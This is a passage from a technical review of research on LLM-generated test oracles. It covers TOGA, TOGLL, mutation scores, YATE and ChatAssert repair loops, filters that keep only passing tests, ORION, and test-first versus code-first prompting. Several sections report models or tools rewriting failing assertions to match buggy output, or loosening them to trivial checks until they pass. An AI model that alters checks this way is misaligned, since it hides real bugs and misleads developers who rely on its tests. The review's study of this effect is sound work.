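| NoException | 44.4 | 0.77% |
| TOGA, all oracles | 64.4 | 0.38% |
| TOGA, assertions only | 18.2 | 0.16% |

The baseline found 69% as many bugs as TOGA with twice the precision. On average, it also found 4.7 bugs that TOGA missed, presumably because TOGA had added a wrong oracle that made the test fail on the fixed program too. This agrees with the replication, in which two-thirds of the detections needed no oracle.

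Since nobody will read 260 failing tests, Liu and colleagues proposed a measure called Found@K, based on how many bugs a developer would find by checking only the top *K* failing tests for each bug:

Found@K = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ σ(*r*ᵢ ≤ *K*)

Here *n* is the number of bugs, *r*ᵢ is the rank of the first effective test for bug *i* (infinite if there is none), and σ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A bug whose first effective test is ranked fourth counts for *K* = 5 but not for *K* = 3. The formula gives a share of the bugs, but the published values appear to be bug counts, since the text describes a gain of 5.3 as 5.3 more bugs.

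The measure requires ranking the tests. Liu and colleagues ranked them with an outlier detector, on the theory that tests that reveal bugs are rare and look different from false alarms. For example, a test scores highly if it triggers an exception that no other test triggers.

| Approach and order of tests | Found@1 | Found@3 | Found@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoException, random | 11.81 | 22.91 | 35.93 |
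| TOGA, random | 9.89 | 20.85 | 39.09 |
| NoException, ranked | 13.74 | 26.38 | 37.52 |
| TOGA, ranked | 15.19 | 29.59 | 45.30 |

If the tests are in random order, a developer with time to check only one or three per bug would do better without TOGA, because its extra false alarms push the useful tests down the list. When the tests were ranked, TOGA did better at every cut-off, but checking the top test for every bug in Defects4J would still reveal only about 15 of the 835 bugs.

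Liu and colleagues combined these changes into an evaluation method called TEval+. It generates inputs from the buggy version, repeats the runs, removes duplicate tests, includes NoException and ranks the failures. They acknowledge that one setting is still unrealistic, because EvoSuite runs only on the classes that the fix changed, which assumes that the developer already knows roughly where the bug is.

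### TOGLL and its training data

Hossain and Dwyer had the model write the assertion itself instead of choosing from a list of candidates. They fine-tuned (trained further) seven small code models, with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on tests from 110 open-source Java projects, and compared six prompts. The models averaged 55.4% accuracy when given only the test input. Adding the documentation raised this to 64.4%, while adding the method's signature (its name, parameters and return type) instead raised it to 75%, and adding its full code raised it to 77%. Documentation made no further difference once the prompt included the signature or the code.

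Their final system, TOGLL, prompted CodeParrot, one of the smallest models, with the full method and its documentation. On the 25 projects from the TOGA replication, it produced 3.8 times as many correct assertions as TOGA and 4.9 times as many correct exception oracles. It also found more of the real bugs in Defects4J. Konstantinou and colleagues report that about 25% of TOGLL's assertions were still false alarms and about 5% did not compile.

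Hossain and Dwyer are right that TOGLL's assertions are not regression oracles, because the model never runs the code. But it learned from EvoSuite's assertions, which are regression oracles, and it was judged mainly by whether its assertions passed on the current program. A model that reproduced EvoSuite's assertions perfectly and always passed would predict what the code does. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that this training limits how well TOGLL can capture intended behaviour.

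A model trained on recorded behaviour could still learn what methods with certain names usually do, since most of that behaviour was presumably correct. When the prompt contains only the signature, the model also has no buggy code to copy, and it reaches an accuracy of 75%. But the version that Hossain and Dwyer chose is given the full method.

### Mutation score as a measure of oracles

An assertion can pass because it checks very little, so these studies also measure how well it would catch bugs. *Mutation testing* makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as replacing `size > 0` with `size > 1`. A test *kills* a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Some changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so no test can kill those mutants.

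*Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* ran 34,378 inputs for which TOGA had written a correct assertion, with no assertion, with EvoSuite's assertion and with TOGA's. The inputs alone killed 20,597 of 51,385 mutants. Adding EvoSuite's assertions killed 9,814 more, and adding TOGA's instead killed 6,893 more. TOGA's assertions killed only 105 mutants that EvoSuite's tests had missed, a 0.3% increase over the number EvoSuite's tests killed.

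The main reason is that TOGA's correct assertions were weak. Half of them checked only that a value was not null, compared with 10% of EvoSuite's. One mutant of a web request library lacked the line that sets the request method. EvoSuite's assertion compared the method's name with the expected one and caught the change, while TOGA's checked that the name was not null and missed it. Many of TOGA's 105 successes came from reusing a constant in the test input as the expected value, which also produced some of its wrong assertions. TOGLL did better, killing 1,023 mutants that EvoSuite's assertions missed, but it killed 17% fewer in total than EvoSuite did.

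Mutation scores give EvoSuite an advantage. To calculate one, researchers keep only the assertions that pass on the current program and then alter that program, which is fair if the program is correct. Suppose the program is the buggy `median`. The assertion `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3` passes, so they keep it, and it kills a mutant that returns the lower middle element, 2. The correct assertion, `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5`, fails, so they discard it. If a mutation repaired the bug, the wrong assertion would get credit for killing that mutant too.

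A mutation score measures how precisely an assertion checks the program's current behavior. It distinguishes exact checks from empty ones, but a regression oracle can score well even when the program is wrong.

### Judging assertions and writing them

Konstantinou and colleagues tested whether models go by what a program does or by what it should do. They gave four models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Codestral, two tasks. In the first, the model saw a test input with an assertion and had to say whether the assertion was correct.

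The code and the assertion could each be correct or wrong, which gives four combinations. The correct assertions came from EvoSuite tests on 24 Java projects. A mutation tool produced the wrong code, and the wrong assertions had failed on the correct code. The table shows how often each model gave the correct verdict when the prompt included the whole class and the documentation.

| Model | Correct code, correct assertion | Wrong code, correct assertion | Correct code, wrong assertion | Wrong code, wrong assertion |
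|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% | 81.1% | 96.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% | 62.5% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% | 48.4% | 77.0% |

The most important comparison is between the first two columns, where the assertions are correct and only the code differs. Every model accepted fewer assertions when the code was wrong, by 7 to 16 percentage points. A model that judged only by intended behaviour would have given the same answers in both columns, while one that only compared the assertion with the code would have rejected nearly everything in the second. The models' results fell between these two, and the three general-purpose models also tended to reject assertions whatever the code.

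A low score in the first column does not always mean that the model got the behaviour wrong. When the researchers asked for reasons, GPT sometimes rejected an assertion as too trivial to be useful, even though it predicted that the assertion would pass. In another case, it based its reason on the altered code, giving −2 as a method's expected return value when the correct value was the largest integer that Java can store.

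The experiment's wrong assertions came from running the correct program, so they would rarely match the particular fault in the wrong code. In the `median` example, this would mean judging assertions like 2.5 and 6 against the buggy function, but hardly ever 3. The high accuracy in the last column therefore doesn't show that a model would reject a misguided assertion.

Konstantinou and colleagues tried two changes to GPT-4o-mini's prompt. One asked the model to summarise the method before judging, and the other warned it that the code might be buggy. Overall accuracy changed only slightly, and the model still relied on the code.

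Names mattered more, with developer-chosen names adding up to 15.4 percentage points of accuracy in this judging task. The researchers replaced the names in 1,000 developer-written tests with generic ones like EvoSuite's. For example, the test `shouldThrowForExistingPath` became `test0`, and its variable `path` became `var0`. With the class in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 58.2% when the test names changed and to 47.1% when the variable names changed as well. Codestral's accuracy fell by at most 6.6 points. A name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` works as a short specification because it almost gives the oracle. A tool that takes its inputs from EvoSuite loses that information.

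In the second task, the models wrote the assertion themselves, and all the code was correct. With the class in the prompt, 62% to 77% of their assertions compiled and passed. This rate was higher than their accuracy at judging for three of the four models and almost equal to it for Codestral. Most failures were wrong expectations, not compilation errors. Among the assertions that compiled, between 14% (DeepSeek V3) and 28% (GPT-3.5-turbo) failed on correct code, compared with 47.5% for TOGA.

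When the researchers asked for five assertions per input, at least one passed in up to 97.34% of cases. This is of little help in finding bugs. Although the assertion that passes on correct code is the right one, keeping whichever assertion passes would favour a wrong one if the code had a bug, and a developer doesn't know in advance whether it does.

Konstantinou and colleagues also compared the mutation scores of the passing assertions with those of EvoSuite's assertions for the same inputs. The models scored between 18.0% and 20.6%, and EvoSuite between 17.1% and 19.8%. The models scored higher in all but one of twelve comparisons, but never by more than 2.4 points. The researchers acknowledge that the models' scores were helped by allowing up to five different assertions per input. The scores also include mutants killed by a crash, which requires no assertion. These made up two-thirds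 of the kills by EvoSuite's tests in the TOGA replication.

The paper concludes that models mainly capture actual behaviour, so people should check every oracle and use these tools mostly to guard against later changes. The evidence for this comes from the judging task. The writing task used only correct programs, where actual and intended behaviour are the same, so it cannot show which one a model was following. Studies in which models wrote whole tests from buggy code provide stronger evidence about writing.

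### Newer evidence

GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, is the newest model Konstantinou and colleagues tried. They repeated only the part of the judging task with correct assertions. GPT-5-mini accepted 92.45% of them when it was given the correct class and 65.39% when the code was wrong. This 27-point drop is larger than that of any older model, which fits the finding of Zhao and colleagues that reasoning helps a model work out what a program returns, right or wrong. Even so, GPT-5-mini accepted about two-thirds of the assertions that contradicted the code. It may have recognised the intended behaviour or overlooked a small change to the code, but the experiment does not show which.

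In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) showed models buggy code and had them write oracles for it. They took 36 recent bugs from open-source Java projects and, for each one, a developer's test that exposed it. They removed the assertions and asked the models to write new ones, without saying that the code contained a bug. Both models, the code model StarCoder and GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, are old.

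The published results include the share of tests that compiled, the share that failed on the buggy version, the share that passed on the fixed version, and the share that failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. If all four shares were calculated over the same runs, the share of each kind of test can be worked out by subtraction.

| Given with the test input | Effective | Fail-both | Neutral | Misguided | Did not compile |
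|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 50.6% |
| The buggy method | 40.4% | 12.7% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 40.8% |
| The whole buggy class | 53.6% | 17.2% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 23.7% |

The models rarely asserted the buggy behaviour, even when they could see it. In the work on whole tests, misguided tests outnumbered effective ones, but here the developer had already chosen an input that exposes the bug, so any correct assertion on the affected value would be effective. The prompt presumably also kept the developer's names, which can hint at the answer. The misguided share may also be an underestimate, because the models often wrote several assertions per test, and a test with one misguided assertion and another that is simply wrong would count as fail-both.

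The best setup gave GPT-4o-mini the whole class and three example tests from the same project, and it produced an effective test in 74.4% of runs. Asking the model to reason step by step made the results worse, largely because fewer than half of the tests then compiled.

The study by Bodicoat and colleagues leaves out bugs that an exception alone would reveal, which avoids one of the faults that Liu and colleagues identified. Another of those faults is worse here. A developer who writes a test to expose a bug usually knows what the bug is, so the input carries even more information about it than one that EvoSuite generates from the fixed program. Bodicoat and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that they did not test the models on code without bugs, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary code and no realistic precision.

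GPT-5-mini only judged assertions, so its results do not fill that gap. Neither study measures how often a newer model would write an assertion that exposes a bug when given EvoSuite's inputs and the buggy program, or how many false alarms a developer would have to read to find the bug.

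## Replacing a failing assertion with what the program returned

Most tools that write whole tests run each test as soon as a model has written it. If the test fails, they treat the test as wrong and the code as right. They either rewrite the assertion until the test passes or discard the test, rather than leave the failure for a developer to read. Both methods work well on correct code. On buggy code, rewriting can make the buggy output the expected answer, and discarding removes the tests that found the bug.

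### How many generated tests fail

In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis had three models from 2024 write tests for every method in six open-source Java projects. After each attempt, the model received the error messages and could revise its tests, for up to five rounds. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

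| Model | Tests written | Compiled | Passed | Failed, among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12,158 | 84.3% | 53.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19,922 | 83.0% | 65.6% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13,239 | 79.1% | 57.3% | 27.6% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, almost 43%, for tests in which at least one assertion fails. By the paper's formula, that figure includes tests that did not compile, which make up nearly half of it. Some of the remaining failures were unrelated to the expected value and came from badly configured *mocks*, objects that replace the parts of a program a test is not meant to check.

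Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 895 complex Java functions. Each model wrote a test file for every function under each of four prompting methods, which gave 14,320 files. Of these, 3,991 were unusable, mostly because they did not compile, stopped with an error or contained only a placeholder. Assertions with the wrong expected result made 623 files unusable, which is 15.6% of the unusable files but only 4.4% of all files. Another 707 files stopped on an exception that the test did not expect. Some of those may be oracle errors too, because a test with no exception check implicitly asserts that none will occur.

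Shi and colleagues counted files for self-contained functions, while the other study counted individual tests in full projects, where mocks and other classes add ways to fail. The gap between 4.4% and the 21% to 37% in the table therefore does not show that newer models make fewer oracle errors. Both studies used the current program as the reference, so a test that failed because it had found a real bug would count as wrong.

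Few failing tests reveal a bug. *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2024) measured this on Defects4J. Tests from the best model, DeepSeek-Coder 6B, found 8 of 163 bugs, and 0.74% of its failing tests revealed one. Many of the others did not build. The models were small and are now old, but the result helps explain why tools treat a failing test as wrong. A tool that always did so would have been right about more than 99% of that model's failing tests.

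### Overwriting the expected value

YATE (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025), a test generator for Java, repairs faulty tests instead of discarding them, because their inputs may reach code that no other test reaches. It first repairs tests that do not compile. If a test compiles but fails, YATE changes its oracle in three steps.

YATE first handles simple values. It runs the test, records the value the program produced and writes it into the assertion in place of the expected number or text. It reverses assertions that have no explicit value, so a failing check that something is true becomes a check that it is false.

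The second step deals with exceptions. If the program throws an exception, YATE replaces the last assertion with one that expects that exception, unless the exception's type suggests a badly configured mock. If the test expected an exception and none occurred, YATE changes the check to require that the call finish without one.

In the third step, YATE sends any remaining failures back to the model with the error log and an instruction to fix the oracle to match what happened when the test ran. By default, YATE repeats this up to three times, and it undoes any change that stops the test from compiling.

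The first step gives the following result on the four tests from the `median` example when the code under test is the buggy program.

| Test as written | Buggy program returns | Test after repair | Kind of test before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `median([3,1,2]) == 2` | 2 | Unchanged | Neutral, still neutral |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3` | 3 | Unchanged | Misguided, still misguided |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` | 3 | `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3` | Effective, now misguided |
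| `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 6` | 7 | `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 7` | Fail-both, now misguided |

The effective test is now identical to the misguided one. All four tests pass, and three of them would fail if someone fixed the bug.

The exception rule can likewise turn a crash into expected behavior. Suppose the programmer had written `len(s) / 2` with a single slash. In Python this gives a floating-point number, which can't index a list, so every call to `median` would raise a `TypeError`. The repaired tests would then require that error.

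A repaired assertion is a regression oracle, like the ones EvoSuite records. The YATE paper also makes this comparison. But EvoSuite uses only the program's output, while the model had already derived 2.5 from some other source, such as the function's name, so the repair deletes the only evidence that the program might be wrong.

With one prompt per class, 90.2% of YATE's tests passed, compared with 50.5% for a plain loop that only feeds error messages back to GPT-4o-mini. The largest difference was in a client library for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, where 98.8% of the plain loop's tests compiled but only 14.2% passed. With YATE, 98.2% passed. Across all six projects, line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, was 60.7% with YATE and 33.5% with the plain loop.

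To measure each part's contribution, the developers replaced YATE's oracle repair with plain feedback to the model. Line coverage fell to 49.3% and the mutation score fell from 41.4% to 31.9%. Both measures exclude failing tests, so making a failing test pass can only raise them, whether or not its expected value is right. Both are also calculated as if the current program were correct. Neither could show how many effective tests YATE had overwritten, and the experiment included no buggy versions to count them with.

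### Keeping only the tests that pass

Other tools delete the failing tests. TestGen-LLM, which extends existing test suites, keeps a new test only if it builds, runs reliably and increases coverage. Some tools, such as CoverUp, can hardly avoid deleting failing tests. CoverUp asks the model for tests of code that the suite has not yet reached, and it can measure coverage only if every test passes.

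After this filter, the tests can't reveal a bug already in the program. Effective tests and fail-both tests fail on the buggy program, so the filter removes them and keeps only neutral and misguided tests. Of the four `median` tests, it keeps `median([3,1,2]) == 2` and `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3` and deletes the only one that finds the bug. Generating more tests or using a better model can't change this, because every test the filter keeps passes on the buggy program.

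Because Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that failed, their counts for SciPy, Qiskit and pandas show what such a filter would have done. The table divides the tests by their result on the faulty program.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed, which a filter would keep | 2,838 | 2,614 | 5,575 |
| Misguided tests among them | 21% | 11% | 29% |
| Tests that failed, which a filter would delete | 645 | 741 | 4,003 |
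| Effective tests among them | 14% | 11% | 11% |

Misguided tests make up a larger share of the filtered suites than of all the tests the model wrote. About one in nine of the deleted tests had found the fault, compared with 0.74% on Defects4J. The conditions were unusually favourable for finding faults, because every program contained a planted fault that some model-written test could catch. In ordinary code, most deleted tests would be false alarms, so how many fault-finding tests a filter deletes depends on how likely the code is to be wrong.

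The count also misses some losses, because the researchers classified only the final version of each test. If the model wrote an effective test in the first round and then changed the assertion to make it pass, they counted it as misguided or neutral. Misguided tests grow more common over such rounds, as the next section describes.

### Assertions that get looser

A model can also rewrite its own failing assertion to be easier to pass, rather than copying the program's output into it. *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (Li, Yu and Yuan, 2026) describes how repeated rounds of feedback push models toward these easier assertions.

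ChatAssert is a tool that generates an assertion, runs it and asks the model to fix any failure. In one example, the test adds a connection to a Java connection manager, which keeps connections in named pools. The model first asserted that the pool called "default" held exactly one connection. This failed because the test had put the connection in a different pool. The model then asserted that "default" held more than zero connections, which failed for the same reason. On its third attempt, it asserted only that the connection manager was not null. This passed, but it would also pass if adding a connection did nothing.

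To measure the effect, Li and colleagues removed an assertion from each of 500 tests in 38 open-source Java projects and compared methods for replacing it, treating the current program as correct. They tested ChatAssert, a single query without repair, and their own method, DCAware. As a lower bound, they included a dummy assertion that always passes.

The table gives the share of assertions that passed and their strength. The researchers measured strength as the number of mutants each test killed, relative to the number killed with the developer's original assertion. They compared strength only on problems where every method had passed, 152 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 183 for GPT-5-mini.

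| Method | Qwen3-Coder-30B: passed | Qwen3-Coder-30B: strength | GPT-5-mini: passed | GPT-5-mini: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy assertion | – | 39.8% | – | 41.9% |
| Single query | 55.0% | 92.8% | 61.4% | 91.7% |
| ChatAssert | 68.4% | 87.5% | 73.2% | 86.3% |
| DCAware | 80.8% | 93.7% | 88.2% | 92.8% |

ChatAssert's assertions passed more often than the single query's but killed about 5 percentage points fewer mutants. The dummy assertion killed about 40% because some mutants crash the test before it reaches an assertion. Excluding those mutants, ChatAssert's assertions killed about a tenth fewer than the single query's.

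Repair still did better overall on Li and colleagues' own measure, which covers all the problems that had mutation results and gives a failing assertion a score of zero. ChatAssert scored 59.0% and 61.6% with the two models, against 50.8% and 54.6% for the single query. Replacing a failing assertion with a loose one that passes raises the score because the loose one catches some later changes.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the repair loop, because ChatAssert's prompts were more than twenty times as long as the single query's and included retrieved material. Li and colleagues also found that assertions that first passed in later rounds were weaker than those that passed at once. Some of that difference probably comes from the problems themselves, since later rounds included only those the model had already failed.

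Loosening an assertion does less harm than overwriting its expected value. If a model changed `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` to `median([1,2,3,4]) > 1`, it would turn an effective test into a neutral one, which misses the bug but doesn't fail when someone fixes the code.

DCAware avoids repair by giving the model more information before it writes the assertion. It supplies the relevant code, and the model lists expressions to evaluate. A debugger pauses the test where the assertion will go and evaluates them, and the model then writes the assertion in a single attempt. With these values, the pass rate rose from 72.4% to 80.8% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 80.4% to 88.2% for GPT-5-mini.

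The debugger shows what the current program does, which fits the study's assumption that the program is correct. With the buggy `median`, the model could ask for the value of `median([1,2,3,4])`, see 3 and assert 3. It would then write the same misguided test as YATE, but without an assertion failing first.

### What happens to the misguided tests later

Charoosaei and colleagues carried misguided tests forward through later versions of the projects, for up to 49 pull requests, and most of the tests kept protecting their faults. Almost all the others dropped out because a developer had rewritten the faulty lines. The generated tests started to detect the fault in only seven of the 2,480 pairs of a fault and a misguided test, each time because a test other than the misguided one, in the same file, crashed because of new code.

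This persistence mostly reflects how rarely developers rewrote the faulty lines, since nothing in the experiment would prompt anyone to correct a misguided test while it passed. The projects' own tests better indicate whether someone would have noticed the fault. A developer's test later failed on the fault for 36.3% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

The researchers then simulated projects that keep merging faulty changes. In 246 runs, they added at most one new fault at each of a project's later pull requests, along with a misguided test that protected it. By the end, the average codebase contained between 10 and 13 faults, and generated tests still protected 83% to 92% of them. Developers' tests had caught 14% to 30%. Charoosaei and colleagues describe this as a deliberately adverse stress test and do not claim that real faults build up this way.

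### When the current behaviour is the right baseline

Whether overwriting an assertion is reasonable depends on what the test is for. In *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) separate regression testing, which checks whether a change has altered behaviour that should stay the same, from conformance testing, which checks the program against an external requirement. For a regression test, the current output is the right expected value, even if it is odd, because other programs may depend on it.

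Overwriting also corrects real mistakes. If the code under test is the corrected `median`, the failing test `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 6` becomes `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 5.5`, which is right. The YATE paper defends its method on the grounds that it is hard to tell whether a passing assertion should fail, whereas in regression testing a failing assertion is easy to fix by looking at the output.

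*Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (Lee, Teh and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that its test generator, MockMill, treats every failure as a problem with the test. MockMill sends the error log back to the model until the test passes or the attempts run out. The paper adds that users who suspect a bug in the program can inspect the failing tests themselves.

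The argument is strongest for long-used code whose behaviour people have come to accept, and much weaker for a change that someone has just written. Charoosaei and colleagues checked whether the behaviour that misguided tests protected had existed before the pull request. In 99.8% of the cases they could compare, it had not. The behaviour in those cases was as new as the fault, so no one could have come to rely on it.

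It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a test was based on the requirement or on what the program did. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. If the program sorts the original list instead, a test copied from its behaviour would enforce the bug, and a developer could mistake the test for a check of the requirement. They note that writing tests from a description doesn't solve this if a model wrote the description from the buggy code.

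### Repairs that leave the assertion alone

A tool can repair a test without changing what it checks. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents ORION, a tool that looks for bugs that a pull request introduces in Python code. A model reads the request's description and the code, then lists which behaviour should change and which should stay the same. ORION generates tests from this list and runs them on the code before and after the change.

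Before running the tests, ORION fixes indentation, misspelled names and missing or invalid imports in a single pass, and checks that the result is valid Python. It never adapts a test's logic to either version because, as Fu and colleagues explain, this could hide a real difference between the two.

Their main example comes from the video downloader yt-dlp. A developer had added a check to catch broken links to Vimeo videos, but it rejected working links too. ORION wrote a test asserting that a post with a working link would still download, which passed on the old version and raised an error on the new one. A rule like YATE's would have changed this test to expect the error.

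Keeping the failures means someone has to sort them. ORION uses fixed rules for the clear cases and a model for the rest. On 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a bug, its best configuration flagged 64% of those that had, but 41% of its warnings were wrong. Fu and colleagues recommend that developers review the warnings instead of using them to block changes automatically. When they ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged requests, it found nine reproducible candidate bugs, and the projects' maintainers confirmed eight. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the limited repair contributed.

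The YATE experiments suggest that a tool can gain a lot from repairing compilation errors, mostly by supplying missing imports and showing the model how to construct the objects a test needs. Line coverage fell from 60.7% to 47.6% when plain feedback replaced this part of YATE, a slightly larger drop than when it replaced the oracle repair. A tool could keep the compilation repairs and show the developer each failing assertion next to the value the program returned. With `median`, the developer would see 2.5 beside 3 and could check which was right, but they would also have to read every false alarm.

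## Writing the tests before or after the code

The tools in the last section act on tests that a model has already written, but a developer can also change what the model sees before it writes them. When one model writes both a program and its tests, what it sees depends largely on which it writes first, because a language model bases each new token on all the earlier text in the conversation. If it writes the program first, a bug in the program can affect the tests' expected outputs, just as a bug in pasted code can.

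Suppose a developer wants a `median` function with tests. In the *test-first* order, the model writes the tests from the request alone, so it has to work out the expected output for [1,2,3,4] from the rule for even lengths. In the *code-first* order, the model writes a buggy function that returns 3 for this input instead of 2.5, and the developer then asks for tests in the same session, where the model can still see that code. If the developer opens a new session for the tests instead, the result depends on what they paste into it. If they paste the function, the model sees the bug again. If they paste only the original request, the model has the same information as in the test-first order, even though the code already exists.

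The test-first order comes from test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test, sees it fail, writes enough code to make it pass and then tidies the code. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that writing a test first does not show that anyone saw a relevant failure. If a test fails because of a missing import, for example, the failure is not evidence that the test checks the missing behaviour.

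### Fault detection with and without the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis compared these arrangements in *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026). They used five models and three collections of Python tasks: HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests), MBPP, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks are harder and often need external libraries.

Each model wrote ten solutions to every task. The researchers ran the solutions against the collection's own tests and kept only programs that gave a wrong output, discarding any that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. For each task, they then kept the one program that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining bugs were fairly hard to find.

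The experiment imitated a code-first session by inserting the faulty program into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply and then asking for tests. In the test-first order, the model received only the task description in a new conversation. The model could fix tests that did not compile but could not change failing assertions, so it could not replace a correct expected value with the program's output. A fault counted as detected if the model wrote an effective test for it.

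The models detected about 25% of the faults when the tests came before the code and about 14% when they came after. The researchers also gave the models the description and the faulty code together in a fresh prompt, and tried three prompting techniques with the code visible. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement fell below the description alone.

| Model | Code in a fresh prompt | Code earlier in the session | Summary of the code first | Chain of thought | Chain of verification |
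|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Mean | 13.2 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

The last row is the mean of the rows above it. The paper's own averages for the same-session and chain-of-thought columns are one point lower, at 11.7 and 13.4. Every gap in the table is statistically significant.

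The first two columns are nearly the same. Models did slightly worse in two cases and slightly better in three when the faulty program appeared in their own conversation rather than in a fresh prompt. The results depended on whether the model could see the code at all. Adding the description to a prompt that already had the code improved results by only 1.9 points.

The result is therefore less about order than the label "test-first" suggests. The models in the test-first arm never wrote a program, so the experiment does not show whether writing tests first produces better software. A developer who already has the code should get the same benefit by giving a fresh session only the original request.

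Research on reviewing suggests indirectly that a fresh session is not enough by itself. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had a model look for them. A reviewer in a fresh session, which saw the work but not the conversation behind it, had an F1 score of 28.6%. F1 combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are right. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different, and a second review in that session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the fresh and original sessions also differ in whether the reviewer can see the request, so even the small difference has two possible causes.

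### Prompts that ask for more thought

The techniques in the last three columns of the table are common in test-writing tools. With the summary technique, the model described the code before writing the tests. In chain-of-thought prompting, it reasoned about the expected behaviour and the cases worth testing before it wrote the tests. In chain-of-verification prompting, it wrote the tests, answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them, and then corrected the tests.

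None of these did better on average than showing the model the code. Chain of thought and chain of verification led all five models to write more tests, and the summary led three of them to write fewer. With chain of verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults. Built-in reasoning made no clear difference either. GPT-5-mini used it and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not, and both lost about 14 points in the code-first session.

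Verification questions can help only if the model has something to check its answers against. If it assumes the code is correct, it can accurately confirm that `median([1,2,3,4])` returns 3, even though the correct median is 2.5. This is an interpretation, because the experiment did not record how the models answered the questions.

### Reaching a fault and recognising it

The faulty code could have harmed the tests by leading the model to choose inputs that don't expose the fault or to write wrong expected outputs. To tell these apart, the researchers also counted how often a test *triggered* a fault, meaning its input made the faulty program and the reference solution return different results, whatever the assertion expected. The tests `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3` and `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 6` both trigger the bug in `median`, but neither detects it.

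Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates and often the lowest triggering rates. Models that saw the code were often better at finding inputs that exposed the bug, but then wrote the wrong expected outputs for them. Coverage can't explain the result, since tests written from the description alone ran between 96% and 99% of the lines on average, about the same as tests written from both the code and the description.

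Evidence from Defects4J suggested that buggy code also affects which inputs a model chooses. Both findings may hold, because a few ordinary inputs are enough to run every line of a short puzzle, whereas a method in a Java library can have branches that a model would never try without a hint. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis suggest that the quality of the assertions explains the gap, but note that they did not measure this directly.

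### Vague descriptions and shared mistakes

Tests written from a description depend on how good the description is, and real requests are often vague. The researchers repeated the experiment on MBPP with three weakened versions of each task description, which left out information, used vaguer words, or changed the syntax and formatting. Tests written from these versions still detected more faults than tests written with the code in view, by 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points respectively. For some models, a weakened description worked better than the original.

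Their conclusion that the description is the better source whatever its quality goes further than the evidence. MBPP consists of short introductory exercises that have been public for years, and a model can often guess the whole exercise from a fragment. A vague request about a company's billing rules would leave the model with much more to guess.

Hiding the code from the model also doesn't make the tests independent of the code. If a model misreads the request as asking for the upper middle value, it may make the same mistake in the function and in the tests, even in separate sessions. Similarly, Liang and colleagues point out that methods that trust an expected output when several generated programs agree on it can fail, because the programs may share a misconception.

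### Code that the model wrote itself

Huang and colleagues found that incorrect code misled a model less when the model had written it, although shared mistakes might be expected to have the opposite effect. They measured how far test-level accuracy fell when they replaced correct code in the prompt with incorrect code, keeping the task description in both cases. Accuracy fell by an average of 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere, and by 8.5 points when the model had written both versions.

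The results behind this average are noisy. In 12 of the 33 pairings of a model with a dataset, accuracy dropped more with the model's own code than with code from elsewhere. Some values are also hard to believe. CodeLlama's tests on HumanEval were 42.4 points *more* accurate with its own incorrect code than with its own correct code. The six closed models gave steadier results, with an average drop of 20.3 points for code from elsewhere and 13.1 for their own, but on HumanEval the drop was larger for their own code.

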